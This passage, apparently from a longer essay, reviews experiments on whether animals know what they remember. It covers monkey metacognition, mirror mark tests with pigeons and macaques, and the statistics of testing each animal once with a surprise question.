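Another weakness is that monkeys can notice that the picture is missing, and perhaps they decline whenever a trial seems odd. Making these trials rare doesn't remove this problem.

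Templer (2009) dealt with both problems in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis supervised by Hampton. Six monkeys watched Templer hide two raisins under one of four cups. After a delay, they could lift one cup or slide a panel that always had one raisin behind it. Guessing would earn half a raisin on average, so sliding the panel was the better choice whenever a monkey's chance of picking the right cup was below one half.

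The monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose to take and 61% of those they were forced to take. But they found the two back cups harder, and they declined more often when the raisins were there. When Templer analysed the front and back cups separately, the monkeys' advantage on chosen tests was no longer significant. They might have learned to decline when the raisins went under a back cup, and following that outward cue could look like knowledge of their own memory.

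The probes gave clearer evidence. The monkeys declined 96% of the probes, in which Templer hid no raisins under the cups, compared with 31% of ordinary tests. The difference was already large in the first session. Two monkeys declined every probe, so they can't have learned to do so by taking probes and failing.

To test whether the monkeys declined trials just because they were odd, Templer made some trials odd in a way that should help memory, by hiding the raisins under the same cup twice. She used longer delays than usual so that memory had room to improve. If oddness made monkeys decline, they should have declined more of these tests. They declined 33%, compared with 56% when she hid the raisins once at the same delays. All six monkeys declined fewer, though for two of them the difference was slight.

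But Templer's design lacked one of the strengths of the 2001 experiment, because the cups and the panel were within the monkeys' reach at the same time. A monkey that has forgotten where the two raisins are still knows where the single raisin is. It may go there just because no cup attracts it, without knowing that it has forgotten anything. This would explain the results of the probes and the double hiding equally well. The two experiments are stronger together, because Hampton's rules out this kind of response competition and Templer's makes it unlikely that monkeys just decline whatever is strange.

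Later studies have replicated the basic findings. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), rhesus monkeys tend to decline tests after longer delays or when they have seen nothing to remember. Pigeons can report where they have just pecked but have not reliably passed tests of this kind.

### Transfer to new tasks

A monkey that has learned to detect its own uncertainty, and not just to avoid particular stimuli, should be able to signal it in a task where it has never practised doing so. Kornell, Son and Terrace tested this in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), using monkeys that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. The monkeys then had to bet on their answers in a memory task, where they looked for the one picture among nine that they had seen shortly before.

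After answering, but before finding out whether it was right, the monkey touched one of two icons. The risky icon added three tokens if the answer was right and removed three if it was wrong. The safe icon always added one. The monkey could exchange tokens for food. Choosing the risky icon earned more tokens on average only if the monkey had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

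The monkeys could not have used any particular picture or tone to decide how to bet in both kinds of task, but they could have used their own slowness. Hampton notes that they took longer to give wrong answers and bet less after slow ones. A monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could apply the same rule in the memory task, because hard questions take longer there too. Transfer between the tasks is therefore good evidence that the monkeys weren't relying on outward cues, but weak evidence that they weren't relying on their own hesitation.

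The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys' Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants* presents the bets as evidence that monkeys can reflect on their thoughts. That conclusion is too strong if the monkeys based their bets on how long they took to answer. Their slowness would still give them accurate information about themselves, much like a pigeon's posture after pecking, but an observer who timed their answers could have placed the same bets.

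The ability also seems patchy. Hampton (2019) describes transfer between different kinds of task as real but sometimes weak, and reports that monkeys gain more from declining a test when it is already in view. This would be expected if they use extra cues from the test, such as how familiar the pictures look. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), monkeys avoided difficult questions about which event came first. But in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, Beran and Friedlein asked monkeys to bet on their memory before the test, and most did not adjust their bets to how well they remembered.

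All these monkeys had long training, but Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested 120 monkeys once each with almost no training. A person appeared to hide food in one of two tubes that met in a V. According to Scientific American, a monkey that went to the crook of the V could look into both tubes at once. Monkeys that had watched the hiding tended to go straight to the right place, while those whose view had been blocked by a screen tended to check the middle first. Other monkeys got a single tube, where going to the middle would not have helped, and they seldom went there.

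These monkeys had no chance to learn the right response from earlier trials. Response competition is harder to rule out, because a monkey that has seen the food has a strong reason to go directly to it, while one that hasn't may look around without considering what it knows. The single-tube condition makes aimless searching less likely, but an animal could have a habit of looking wherever it can see the most.

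Even if monkeys consult their memories, it isn't clear how much they find out. Hampton suggests that a monkey might judge how vivid a remembered picture is, or might recall the occasion when it saw the picture. It might also detect only that it has a memory, without knowing the content. This last ability would be enough to explain the 2001 results, since a monkey could learn to touch the test icon when a memory is present, just as it could learn to touch it when a light is on. This would be a very simple form of self-knowledge, but a genuine one, because the memory, unlike the light, isn't visible to an onlooker.

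### A mark that only a mirror shows

The best-known test of what animals know about themselves is the mirror mark test, which Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970. It tests what they know about their bodies. The animal first gets used to a mirror. The experimenter then puts a spot of odourless dye on its face without its noticing, and watches whether it touches the spot on its own face when it looks in the mirror. An animal that felt the dye might touch it anyway, so experimenters can add a second, colourless spot, as CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection* describes. If the animal touches only the coloured spot, it is probably relying on the mirror.

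For an untrained animal, the first trial of the mark test works like an unexpected question. The animal had no reason to expect a mark, and nobody has ever rewarded it for touching one, so if it reaches for its own forehead, it must be using something it already knew about the mirror. On later trials, it might check its face only because it has learned that people put things there. Unlike the questions about pecks and smells, the mark test doesn't require any memory of a past event, because the animal can see the mark in the mirror. The surprise serves only to keep a learned response from being mistaken for self-recognition.

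Gallup argued in *Self recognition in primates* that thinking about oneself requires a sense of identity. Chimpanzees pass the mirror test and monkeys normally fail it, so he saw a divide between apes and monkeys. Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner responded in 1981 with an experiment on three pigeons.

### Pigeons in bibs

*On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes teaching pigeons two separate skills in 10 to 15 hours of training over about ten days. The pigeons first learned, without a mirror, to find blue stickers on their own bodies and peck them for food. Then, with a mirror but no stickers, they learned to use reflections. A blue dot flashed briefly on the wall of the box, and a bird got food if it faced the mirror and then turned round to peck where the dot had been.

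For the test, the experimenters stuck a blue dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck. The dot was just visible below the bib when the bird stood upright, but the bib covered it whenever the bird lowered its head to look. While the mirror was covered, none of the three birds pecked at the dot, which showed that they could neither see nor feel it. When the experimenters uncovered the mirror, the birds began within seconds to bob and peck at the place on the bib that hid the dot. One continued for more than six minutes. They got no food for it, and they had never before had a dot on their bodies while in front of a mirror.

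The pigeons also faced a surprise on their first trial, and they passed. Another laboratory later failed to repeat the result, but Uchino and Watanabe again got trained pigeons to behave this way in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014).

The design closely resembles the two-task experiments with rats. Crystal's laboratory took the rats' success as evidence of a capacity, while Epstein took the pigeons' success as evidence that the test doesn't require that capacity. Both can be right, because the animals had different training. Neither task had rewarded the rats for remembering the detail in question, so they had to remember it without being trained to. The pigeons had practised both pecking dots on their bodies and using a mirror to find things, and the test only required them to combine the two. They had to use the mirror to find a dot in a new place, but they may have treated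 their own breasts like any other location in the box.

In *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (1982), Epstein applied his argument to chimpanzees and children. He wrote that their behaviour in front of mirrors is fully explainable if they have learned how mirrors work, and that they differ from other animals in being able to learn this without lessons. But he conceded that the training that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons need not be what produces it in humans. The pigeon experiment shows that an animal can pass the test by combining trained habits, but not that chimpanzees pass it that way.

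### Two ways to train a monkey

Neng Gong's team in China used much longer training with rhesus monkeys. In the first of two studies (Chang et al., 2015), the researchers shone a laser on the monkeys' faces as they sat in front of a mirror. The laser irritated the skin, so the monkeys felt the spot while seeing it in the mirror. After several weeks, they also touched spots from a weaker laser that they couldn't feel.

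The test was very similar to the monkeys' training. They had practised touching an itch-causing light on their faces in front of a mirror, and then did the same when the light caused no itch. Critics called the touching a simple conditioned response. Gong told Live Science, in *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, that the monkey brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs "software" from training. The touching alone can't show that monkeys have this capacity, although they also began to use the mirror to inspect themselves.

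For the second study, reported in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) therefore aimed the laser at a board beside the monkeys instead of at their faces. The monkeys sat with their heads held still and learned to touch a spot of light that they could see only in the mirror. To do this, they had to link what they saw in the mirror with proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Gong (2017), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Monkeys*, stresses that this training involved no marks on the face or body.

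After several weeks, the researchers projected the light onto the monkeys' faces, and all three touched it. They also passed the standard test with dye, both in the laboratory chair and in their home cages. *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017) reports that the trained monkeys, unlike untrained ones, also used mirrors in their cages to explore parts of their bodies that they couldn't normally see.

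*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021) reports a similar result with even less instruction, though from only one Japanese macaque. For two weeks an experimenter touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. Nobody rewarded her for touching herself. She then reached for a laser spot on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed places she couldn't see directly.

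### A created behaviour or a missing skill

One interpretation is that training created the behaviour. The monkeys in the 2017 experiment had learned to turn a position in the mirror into a position they could reach, and the same rule works for their own faces. On this view they passed for the same reason as the pigeons, and the result is little evidence of what untrained monkeys know. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* raises a similar doubt about an earlier experiment with macaques, noting that it is unclear how such training relates to self-recognition that develops naturally.

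The other interpretation is that the monkeys already had some sense of their own bodies but didn't know how to use a mirror to find things on them. If so, learning to use a mirror would help them pass the test without teaching them anything new about themselves. The Institute of Neuroscience suggests that monkeys may fail because they can't match what they see in the mirror to the position of their bodies. Uchino and Watanabe likewise warn that an animal may fail because it doesn't touch its own body or use mirrors, whatever it knows about itself.

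Untrained monkeys' failures on the mirror mark test don't settle whether monkeys can recognize themselves, as Liu, Liu and Huang note in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (2017). *Wild recognition* (2025) tested 51 wild baboons, using a laser pointer to make the mark. The baboons took an interest in the spot when they could see it directly, but they did not pass the test. Indifference to the spot therefore can't explain their failure, though a lack of skill with mirrors could. Marmosets also failed when experimenters used chocolate paste to make the mark more interesting. But Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, found that monkeys that failed the test used mirrors to examine surgical implants on their heads.

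The best evidence for the missing-skill view is that the trained monkeys used mirrors in their cages to look at hidden parts of their bodies. Nobody had rewarded them for doing this, and there was no light to touch, so a rule about finding lights doesn't explain it. The pigeons' pecking at blue dots isn't comparable evidence. The monkeys' behavior suggests that they had learned that the mirror showed their own bodies and were interested in what they saw.

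This is still knowledge about the body, and it need not include Gallup's sense of identity. A monkey could learn that the hand in the mirror moves whenever its own hand moves, then extend this to its back and teeth. Noticing such a match is not enough for self-recognition, since capuchin monkeys can tell live video of themselves from video with a one-second delay but show no explicit signs of recognizing themselves.

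A recording could help separate the two abilities. If researchers secretly marked a trained monkey and then showed it a video of itself from a minute earlier, the image would no longer move with the monkey, and the rule for converting mirror positions would be useless. If the monkey still reached for its own face, it would be using more than its skill with mirrors.

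## Counting the evidence when each animal can be asked only once

In the mirror test and in the memory tests, only the first trial is a full surprise. The effect of a single trial is easiest to see in people. Chen and Wyble (2015), in *Amnesia for Object Attributes*, had students look for a target on a screen, such as one letter among three numbers, and report which corner it was in. After many of these trials, the students unexpectedly had to pick the letter they had just seen from four options. Only 25% chose correctly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Attention Doesn’t Mean You’ll Remember What You Saw*, which is the rate expected from guessing. When they got the same question on the next trial, between 65% and 95% chose correctly, depending on the version of the experiment.

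The students did better on the second trial because they had learned that the letter might matter and so kept it in mind, not because their memories had improved in those few seconds. Averaging the two trials would have given a respectable score that didn't reflect how they performed on either one.

Animals probably take longer to learn to expect a question, but an experimenter can't see when it happens. The *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* therefore advises against repeating an unexpected-question test, because the animal may start learning on purpose what it used to learn incidentally. It is safest to use one answer from each animal, so getting more answers means testing more animals, which takes a lot of work. Sheridan and colleagues' rats each went through about 160 sessions before giving a first answer about the smells in the maze.

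### What nine correct answers show

All nine of those rats chose the right smell. A rat that guesses between two smells is right half the time, so the probability that nine guessing rats are all right is (1/2)⁹ = 1/512, or about 0.2%.

This is the simplest case of a binomial test. If some animals are wrong, we add the probability of the actual score to the probabilities of all better scores. With nine rats, there are nine ways for exactly one to be wrong and one way for all to be right, so guessing would produce eight or more correct answers with probability 10/512, about 2%. For seven or more, the probability is 46/512, about 9%, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

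| Test | Correct | Probability from guessing | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats: smells in the maze | 9 of 9 | 1 in 512 | 66% to 100% |
| Rats: the same after 15 minutes | 8 of 8 | 1 in 256 | 63% to 100% |
| Rats: later maze experiment with 23 new smells (Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal) | 7 of 7 | 1 in 128 | 59% to 100% |
| Dolphins: where was the ball? | 8 of 8 | 1 in 256 | 63% to 100% |
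| Dogs: where is the uneaten food? | 11 of 12 | 1 in 315 | 62% to 99.8% |

These probabilities are one-sided, meaning they count only scores better than chance. That is usually reasonable, since memory should not make a rat choose the wrong smell. But in the control experiment with two lists of smells (not in the table), a preference for either list would have been meaningful. All seven rats preferred the first list, and Sheridan and colleagues report a probability below 1%, which is correct for a one-sided test (1/128). Counting a unanimous preference for either list doubles the probability to 1/64, or 1.6%, which is still significant.

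The intervals in the table are wide. If rats were right 66% of the time, a group of nine would get a perfect score about once in forty attempts, so the result doesn't quite rule out that accuracy. Rats could reach it by remembering the smell a third of the time and guessing otherwise. The probabilities of the three rat results also can't be multiplied together, because many of the same rats took part in all three tests, and the later answers came after a reward for the first.

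Sheridan and colleagues nevertheless report that the rats did significantly better in the maze than in their last training sessions. Their statistical test treated each rat's single correct answer as a score of exactly 100%, even though a rat that sometimes makes mistakes can also get one answer right. The nine answers are good evidence that the rats were not guessing, but they don't show that surprise improved their memory.

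### What ten animals can miss

Small experiments can easily miss a real ability. With ten animals and two options, guessing produces eight or more correct answers 5.5% of the time, so nine must be right for significance. Suppose that the animals' true accuracy is 70%, about what the best pigeon experiment found. The probability that nine or ten of them are right is then

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

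So the experiment would fail 85% of the time even though the animals remember something.

To detect an accuracy of 70% four times out of five, an experimenter needs about 37 animals. The normal approximation gives this figure as

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37.

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false positive and 0.842 to the 80% chance of success. At 160 sessions per rat, 37 rats would need nearly 6,000 sessions.

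Offering more options requires fewer animals. An animal that is right 70% of the time with two options may be remembering on 40% of trials and guessing on the rest. With four options it would be right on 55% of trials, though guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. Six correct answers out of ten would then be significant, and the experiment would detect the memory about half the time, compared with 15% of the time with two options. But the animal needs a way to give four different answers. The jays that searched under four cups could do this, but pigeons with a red key and a green key could not.

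Another solution is to find subjects that need no training. Davies, Keuneke and colleagues (2024) used computerised feeders that controlled what each wild tit experienced, so the number of birds did not depend on how many the researchers could train. People are even easier to test in large numbers. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, recruited about 25,000 people online, gave each one surprise trial, and analysed the answers as if they came from a single "super subject".

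### Counting animals, not choices

Counting several answers from each animal gives a larger sample, but those answers may not be independent. On their first surprise trials, the pigeons made 22 matching choices out of 32 (68.8%), and 32 random guesses would do at least as well only 2.5% of the time. That 2.5% assumes independent choices, but the 32 choices came from eight birds. A bird that liked red would tend to choose it on all four of its trials, and a bird that learned something on its first trial could use it on the next three.

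The Kentucky team accounted for this by giving each bird one score. Its published statistics imply that six birds matched on three of their four trials and the other two birds matched on two. No bird did worse than chance, so one or two exceptional birds could not have produced the result. This is more reassuring than the overall percentage. Still, the sample was only eight pigeons, and averaging each bird's trials does not make the later ones more surprising to the birds.

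### When chance is not one half

A dog that hears "Repeat!" could do many things, so guessing would rarely succeed. But the chance level isn't zero, because dogs often do the same thing twice. Fugazza and colleagues could estimate that level only from their trials without a command, in which none of the ten dogs repeated its act.

Because the same dogs took both tests, we can compare each dog with itself. At the shortest delay, seven dogs repeated an everyday act after the command but not without it. If the command had made no difference, each of these dogs would have been just as likely to repeat its act only on the trial without the command. In that case, the probability that all seven would repeat it only after the command is 1/128.

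After an hour, dogs repeated three everyday acts and four acts with new objects. The same calculation gives 1/8 for the everyday acts and 1/16 for the acts with new objects, and neither result is significant.

Fugazza and colleagues also compared the surprise trials with ordinary tests of the acts the dogs had practised. The dogs succeeded in 70% of the surprise trials and 84% of the ordinary tests, and the difference was not significant. With one surprise answer from each of ten dogs, a real drop of that size would usually go undetected, so the comparison can't show that surprised dogs remember as well as prepared ones.

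### Missing animals and missing experiments

Sheridan and colleagues write that "all participating rats" answered correctly, but only nine rats took the surprise test. The six slower learners, which never took it, had an accuracy of 77% at the end of training, compared with 87% for the other nine. If these six had taken the test and guessed, about three would have been right, for a total of 12 out of 15. If all 15 rats had guessed, at least 12 would have been right less than 2% of the time. The results therefore still support the conclusion that some rats can pass, but "all" is much less impressive because it excludes the slower learners.

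An animal that doesn't answer causes a similar problem. When dolphins had to remember who had given them the ball, seven chose correctly and the eighth made no choice. If the eighth dolphin is left out, the probability of doing this well by chance is 1/128, or 0.8%. If it is counted as wrong, the probability is 9/256, or 3.5%. Both methods are defensible, but researchers should decide which to use before they see the results.

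Exclusions can be sensible. Nartker and colleagues dropped 126 of the 500 people in their first experiment, for reasons such as failing a colour vision test or making mistakes on the easy trials before the surprise. They had registered these rules in advance, so they could not have chosen them to improve the result.

Selective reporting is harder to detect, because readers don't see unpublished experiments. Suppose twenty laboratories each test five animals that can only guess. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 47%. With nine animals in each laboratory, it falls to 4%. A few unpublished failures therefore could not easily explain the nine rats' result, though they could matter more for weaker results.

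Publishing only significant results also exaggerates how well animals remember. If the animals' true accuracy is 70%, every significant experiment with ten subjects will show at least 90% correct. Something like this may have happened in research on whether people take in objects they do not notice. Nartker and colleagues cite a review which found that many samples were too small and that the effects disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

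### What a failure means

The students who could not name the letter must have identified it a second earlier, because that was how they found its corner. Chen and Wyble call this failure to report a feature one has just used attribute amnesia. If an animal had scored 25% with four options, the chance level, many readers would conclude that its species lacked the relevant kind of memory, though nobody would conclude that about students.

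People don't always fail such tests. *Surprise! Draw the Scene* notes strong evidence that searching for an object often leaves a lasting memory of it, and *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* reports that people do much better when the things they see are new to them. Novelty might be one reason rats did so well with scented lids that were new to the maze, while pigeons and rats did worse when the question was about a key or lever they had pressed thousands of times. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

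The result also depends on the question. Sasin, Markov and Fougnie (2023), in *Meaningful objects avoid attribute amnesia due to incidental long-term memories*, found that people could tell which kind of object they had seen, such as an apple pie rather than a pumpkin pie, but not whether it was whole or cut. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes an experiment in which people saw a coloured square and a colour word. When unexpectedly asked for the square's colour, many gave the colour named by the word instead. When the experimenters removed that answer from the options, only about 10% were wrong. An animal that chooses wrongly may likewise have remembered the event but mixed up two parts of it.

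Failure does not necessarily mean a less developed memory. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* tested 20 adults and 20 children of about five or six on a version of the letter task. The children were better at remembering the letter once it was no longer needed, apparently because adults are better at discarding such information.

Some subjects also know more than they report. In the first experiment by Nartker and colleagues, a red line appeared without warning while people were judging the lengths of two other lines. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these people about the line and made them guess whether it had been on the left or right, and 63.6% guessed correctly. An experiment with only ten such people would have missed this effect more than nine times out of ten.

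Later experiments included trials with no extra object and showed that people lean towards answering "no" when they are unsure. A dog can hold back in a similar way by staying on its carpet, while a pigeon has to choose between red and green. Some of the dogs whose failures puzzled Alexandra Horowitz when she spoke to Brulliard may therefore have remembered more than they showed.

Even so, we cannot tell from the 63.6% which people had seen something. About a quarter of them may have known the side while the rest guessed, or all of them may have had a faint impression. Nartker and colleagues warn against classifying individuals by a single answer, since a person may have blinked, pressed the wrong button or noticed a different feature. The same caution applies to the three dogs out of ten that did not repeat their act.

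A subject can also remember the relevant facts and still make the wrong choice. In *Adults' Performance in an Episodic-Like Memory Task*, Martin-Ordas and Atance (2019) gave 24 students a version of the scrub jays' task. An experimenter hid a popsicle and a box of raisins under two of three boxes, and each student came back after three minutes or an hour to choose one box. All the students preferred popsicles, and ten of the 12 who came back after an hour chose the popsicle even though it had melted. All of them remembered what was under each box, and nearly all judged the delay correctly, but they hadn't used the delay to work out that the popsicle would have melted.

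The students came back some days later for a second trial. Among those who now waited an hour, five of the six who had already found a melted popsicle chose the raisins, compared with one of the six who had not. The students in the letter experiment also improved on their second trial. A second question is poor evidence of incidental memory, but it can help explain why an animal failed the first. An animal that gets the second right understands the question and can remember the answer when it has reason to, so it probably failed the first time because it hadn't stored the detail or hadn't seen that it mattered. If it fails again, it may never have understood the question.

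## What a correct answer rules out and what it leaves open

When an animal correctly answers an unexpected question, the surprise almost completely rules out two alternatives to episodic memory. But the animal can reach the right answer in several other ways, and each needs its own control. Crystal therefore goes too far in arguing that retrieving an episodic memory is "the only solution" when the question is about something the animal stored incidentally.

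| Rival explanation | How it gives the right answer | Does surprise exclude it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned action | The animal picks its answer during the event | Yes | |
| Rule learned on the test | Earlier rewards taught it what to choose | Yes, on the first trial | |
| Habit or general knowledge | It knows what usually happens | No | Varying the event at random |
| Bodily state | It still feels the effects of the event | No | Making every answer follow the same bodily state |
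| Cue at the test | It smells, sees or hears the answer | No | Fresh materials, and people who don't know the answer |
| Short-term memory | The event is still in mind | No | A delay or a distraction |
| Familiarity | One option feels more recent | No | Making the wrong option feel just as recent |
| Fact learned from the event | It keeps the fact and loses the occasion | No | Asking about several details, or about something that has since changed |

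### What surprise excludes

An animal that does not expect the question cannot choose its answer during the event, and on its first surprise trial it has had no chance to learn which answer earns a reward.

Both arguments assume that the question is actually unexpected to the animal, not just meant to be, so the generalisation controls with rats matter a great deal. The arguments also apply only to particular answers. An animal might have a general policy of storing whatever its owner does, as critics suspected of the dogs. But a dog with this policy has not planned an answer, and it still has to remember the demonstration when asked. The policy is therefore a reason to doubt that the dog stored the act incidentally, but not to doubt that it remembered the act.

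### Traces in the body and the room

An animal might answer an unexpected question correctly without remembering the event, because the event can leave traces in its body, such as a pigeon's posture after pecking or the taste in a rat's mouth after a meal. Similarly, a passenger who wakes up on a train with crumbs on their coat can tell that they have eaten, even if they don't remember eating. Such traces are there whether or not a question is expected.

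The *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* warns that hunger and thirst can also indicate how much time has passed. A rat could learn to make one choice when it is slightly hungry and another when it is very hungry, and so seem to remember when something happened.

Other traces are in the room, such as a smell on the floor or a person who glances at the right answer. The usual remedy is to remove the trace or make it the same for every answer. Sato did this fairly well with the lever test, but people who knew the answer were often present during the tests with dogs and dolphins.

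### How long does the memory have to last?

Someone who hasn't been listening can often repeat the last few words when asked "What did I just say?" The question is unexpected and the person hadn't tried to memorise the words, but the words are still in short-term memory. An animal could also answer from short-term memory if the question comes within seconds, as it did for the pigeons and for Sato's rats.

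Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia, can hold a conversation, so he can presumably keep a sentence in mind long enough to reply to it. He might well be able to say which of two levers he pressed two seconds earlier. If so, a correct answer after two seconds does not require episodic memory.

Davies and Clayton define episodic memory as long-term memory, but how long the memory must last is not obvious. Some researchers have asked for a gap of at least 60 minutes because they believed the brain needed that time to make the proteins for a long-term memory. According to the *Toolbox* review, newer research has cast doubt on whether long-term memory needs these proteins, so the 60-minute minimum has lost much of its justification. The 15-minute wait in the scented-lid test is therefore probably long enough.

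Zentall goes further and questions whether episodic memory has to be long-term. He imagines someone who arrives at their front door and can't find their keys. They mentally retrace their steps, remember that a phone call distracted them, and go back to where they took the call. This seems to be episodic memory, although the call was recent. He suggests requiring that the person did not store the memory on purpose, rather than that the memory be old.

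The example is a good objection to the 60-minute rule, but it gives little support to the case for the pigeons. A phone call on the way home is usually at least a few minutes old, and the person has thought about other things since. By the standard of the *Toolbox* review, remembering the call therefore counts as long-term memory. Unintentional storage can't replace the delay as a requirement either, because the words the inattentive listener repeated were also stored unintentionally.

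The meaning of a correct answer seems to depend on whether the information was still in the animal's short-term memory when the question came. Crystal's laboratory tested this with rats that had learned to pick out a smell by its position in a list. After the list, the rats did a different task with other smells, which should have pushed the list out of short-term memory, but they could still answer correctly. They could also answer after an hour, and they did no worse when they had to go back four smells than two.

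These rats expected the question, but a surprise test could also include an interruption. A pigeon could do a short, unrelated task between its peck and the coloured lights. A correct choice would then be more convincing than one after a longer, idle wait, during which the bird might keep the answer in mind or in its posture.

A delay cannot show that the memory is episodic, however, because facts last as well.

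### Recollection and familiarity

Psychologists distinguish familiarity from recollection, which brings back something about the occasion. *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* describes how they separate the two in humans. People study a list and later say, for each item they recognise, whether they remember seeing it, meaning they recall some detail of that moment, or just know that it was there.

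Familiarity can be enough to answer an unexpected question. Zentall notes that someone could answer the dinner question by judging which food seems most familiar, without placing the meal on the previous evening. He accepts that familiarity may have helped his pigeons, for example by leading them to choose the colour for the side that felt more recent.

Crystal's rats still chose smells by position when the timing made familiarity misleading. But that check used expected questions, so it supports the result from the scented maze only if the rats answered expected and unexpected questions in the same way. The dolphins' surprise test included its own check, because the most recent person was the wrong choice.

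Another method measures recollection more directly. It compares how often a subject recognises old items with how often it mistakes new items for old ones, while the experimenter makes it more or less cautious. In the usual model, the proportion of old items that it recognises is

R + (1 − R) × F.

Here R is the probability that the subject recollects an old item, and F is the probability that an item it does not recollect feels familiar enough to accept. As the subject becomes more cautious, F falls towards zero, and so does the rate at which it accepts new items. If it relies on familiarity alone, R is zero, and it eventually stops recognising old items too. If R is 0.3, it will still recognise about 30% of old items while accepting almost no new ones.

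The *Toolbox* review describes how Fortin, Wright and Eichenbaum used this method with rats in 2004. The rats smelled a list of odours in cups of scented sand. Half an hour later, they were given the same odours again, along with new ones. They got food for digging if the odour was new and for going to an empty cup at the back of the cage if it was old. The researchers changed the height of the cup and the size of the rewards to make the rats more or less willing to dig. The rats' choices fitted a mixture of recollection and familiarity, but fitted familiarity alone after damage to the hippocampus.

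This is good evidence that rats have something like recollection. But the method needs many answers at each level of caution, and a rat can answer only one fully unexpected question. These rats also had long training and probably expected a test. A researcher could instead test many animals once each, at different levels of caution. That might be practical with wild birds at computerised feeders, but hardly with rats that need months of training.

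### Does the question have to be unexpected?

A correct answer to an unexpected question has many possible explanations, so it is not sufficient evidence of episodic memory. Some researchers still consider surprise necessary. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) argues that the question "must be unexpected", because an animal that expects it can simply link a response to its past action. Zentall is more cautious. He accepts that people can form episodic memories on purpose, but doubts that anyone could tell such memories apart from learned rules in an animal that can't speak.

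Surprise is not necessary for episodic memory itself. A couple at their own wedding know that they will want to remember the day, and this doesn't make their memories of it any less episodic. Surprise also doesn't seem necessary for good evidence of episodic memory. When people study a list and report which items they remember, they usually know that a test is coming, and psychologists accept their reports as evidence of recollection.

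An experimenter can let an animal expect the question but make planning useless, as with the smell lists of unpredictable length. Surprise is still the most direct way to prevent planning, and it is needed to find out whether animals store details they have no reason to store.

A subject can also have episodic memory and still fail a test, since humans fail some of the tasks designed for animals. Martin-Ordas and Atance ran the popsicle experiment both with real food and on paper, with similar results. In the paper version, 76% of the students who had to imagine waiting an hour chose the popsicle, though 91% remembered which box held which food.

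*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* cites research by Holland and Smulders showing that people use full episodic memory in a what-where-when task modelled closely on the animal studies. This makes the task a reasonable one to give animals, but it does not show that an animal that passes is using episodic memory in the same way.

### Memory without reliving

Better controls can weaken most of the explanations in the table, but no control would satisfy some sceptics. Tulving came to believe that episodic memory requires autonoetic consciousness, or conscious reliving. He opened his book *Elements of Episodic Memory* by calling the remembering of past events uniquely human, according to *The constructive nature of memories in insects*. A later definition, quoted in *Perspectives on Episodic-Like and Episodic Memory*, calls episodic memory "probably unique to humans". If episodic memory requires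 conscious reliving, a correct answer from a rat cannot show it, because the answer does not reveal whether the rat relived anything.

In *Episodic Memory in Animals*, the philosophers Boyle and Brown (2024) reply that Tulving gave conflicting accounts of this kind of consciousness and little evidence that episodic memory requires it. They also argue that reliving seems to have parts that experiments can detect, such as representing the layout of a scene and the order of events. Finally, they acknowledge that an animal might behave as if it were conscious without experiencing anything, but nobody can completely rule this out for other people either, and scientists still study human minds.

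Science does not need that kind of certainty, as the last reply says, but the evidence about people is much better because they can at least describe reliving an event. The reply about parts is useful for planning experiments, but finding a part does not show that the experience is there. A rat that picks the third-last smell represents the order of the smells, but a ship's log also represents the order of events without reliving them. Unexpected questions therefore do not resolve Tulving's doubt, and the term "episodic-like memory" remains a sensible way to avoid the issue.

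### Can animals think about the past at all?

Hoerl and McCormack proposed in 2019 that animals may not represent past times at all. On their account, an animal has a model of how things are now and updates it whenever something changes. It can do this, and keep track of how much time has passed, without thinking of an earlier event.

Zentall describes a chimpanzee whose behaviour fits this account. The chimpanzee, who had learned to use symbols, watched someone put food outside her enclosure. When a different caretaker arrived later, she pointed to the symbol for the food and then towards where it was. She may have remembered seeing the food, or she may have just known where it was.

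Updating explains the tests without a taught question especially well, since in most of them the animal has to work out where to find food. It explains Sato's lever test less naturally, because both levers slid back into the wall after the press and nothing in the rat's surroundings depended on which one it had pressed. The theory could still cover this case if the rat's model included an entry such as "left lever, pressed two seconds ago".

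Boyle and Brown object that updating is not clearly simpler than episodic memory, because it needs several components of its own. They add that updating could in principle explain even sophisticated human behaviour, though sometimes very implausibly. These are good reasons not to treat updating as the default explanation, but they do not show that it is wrong.

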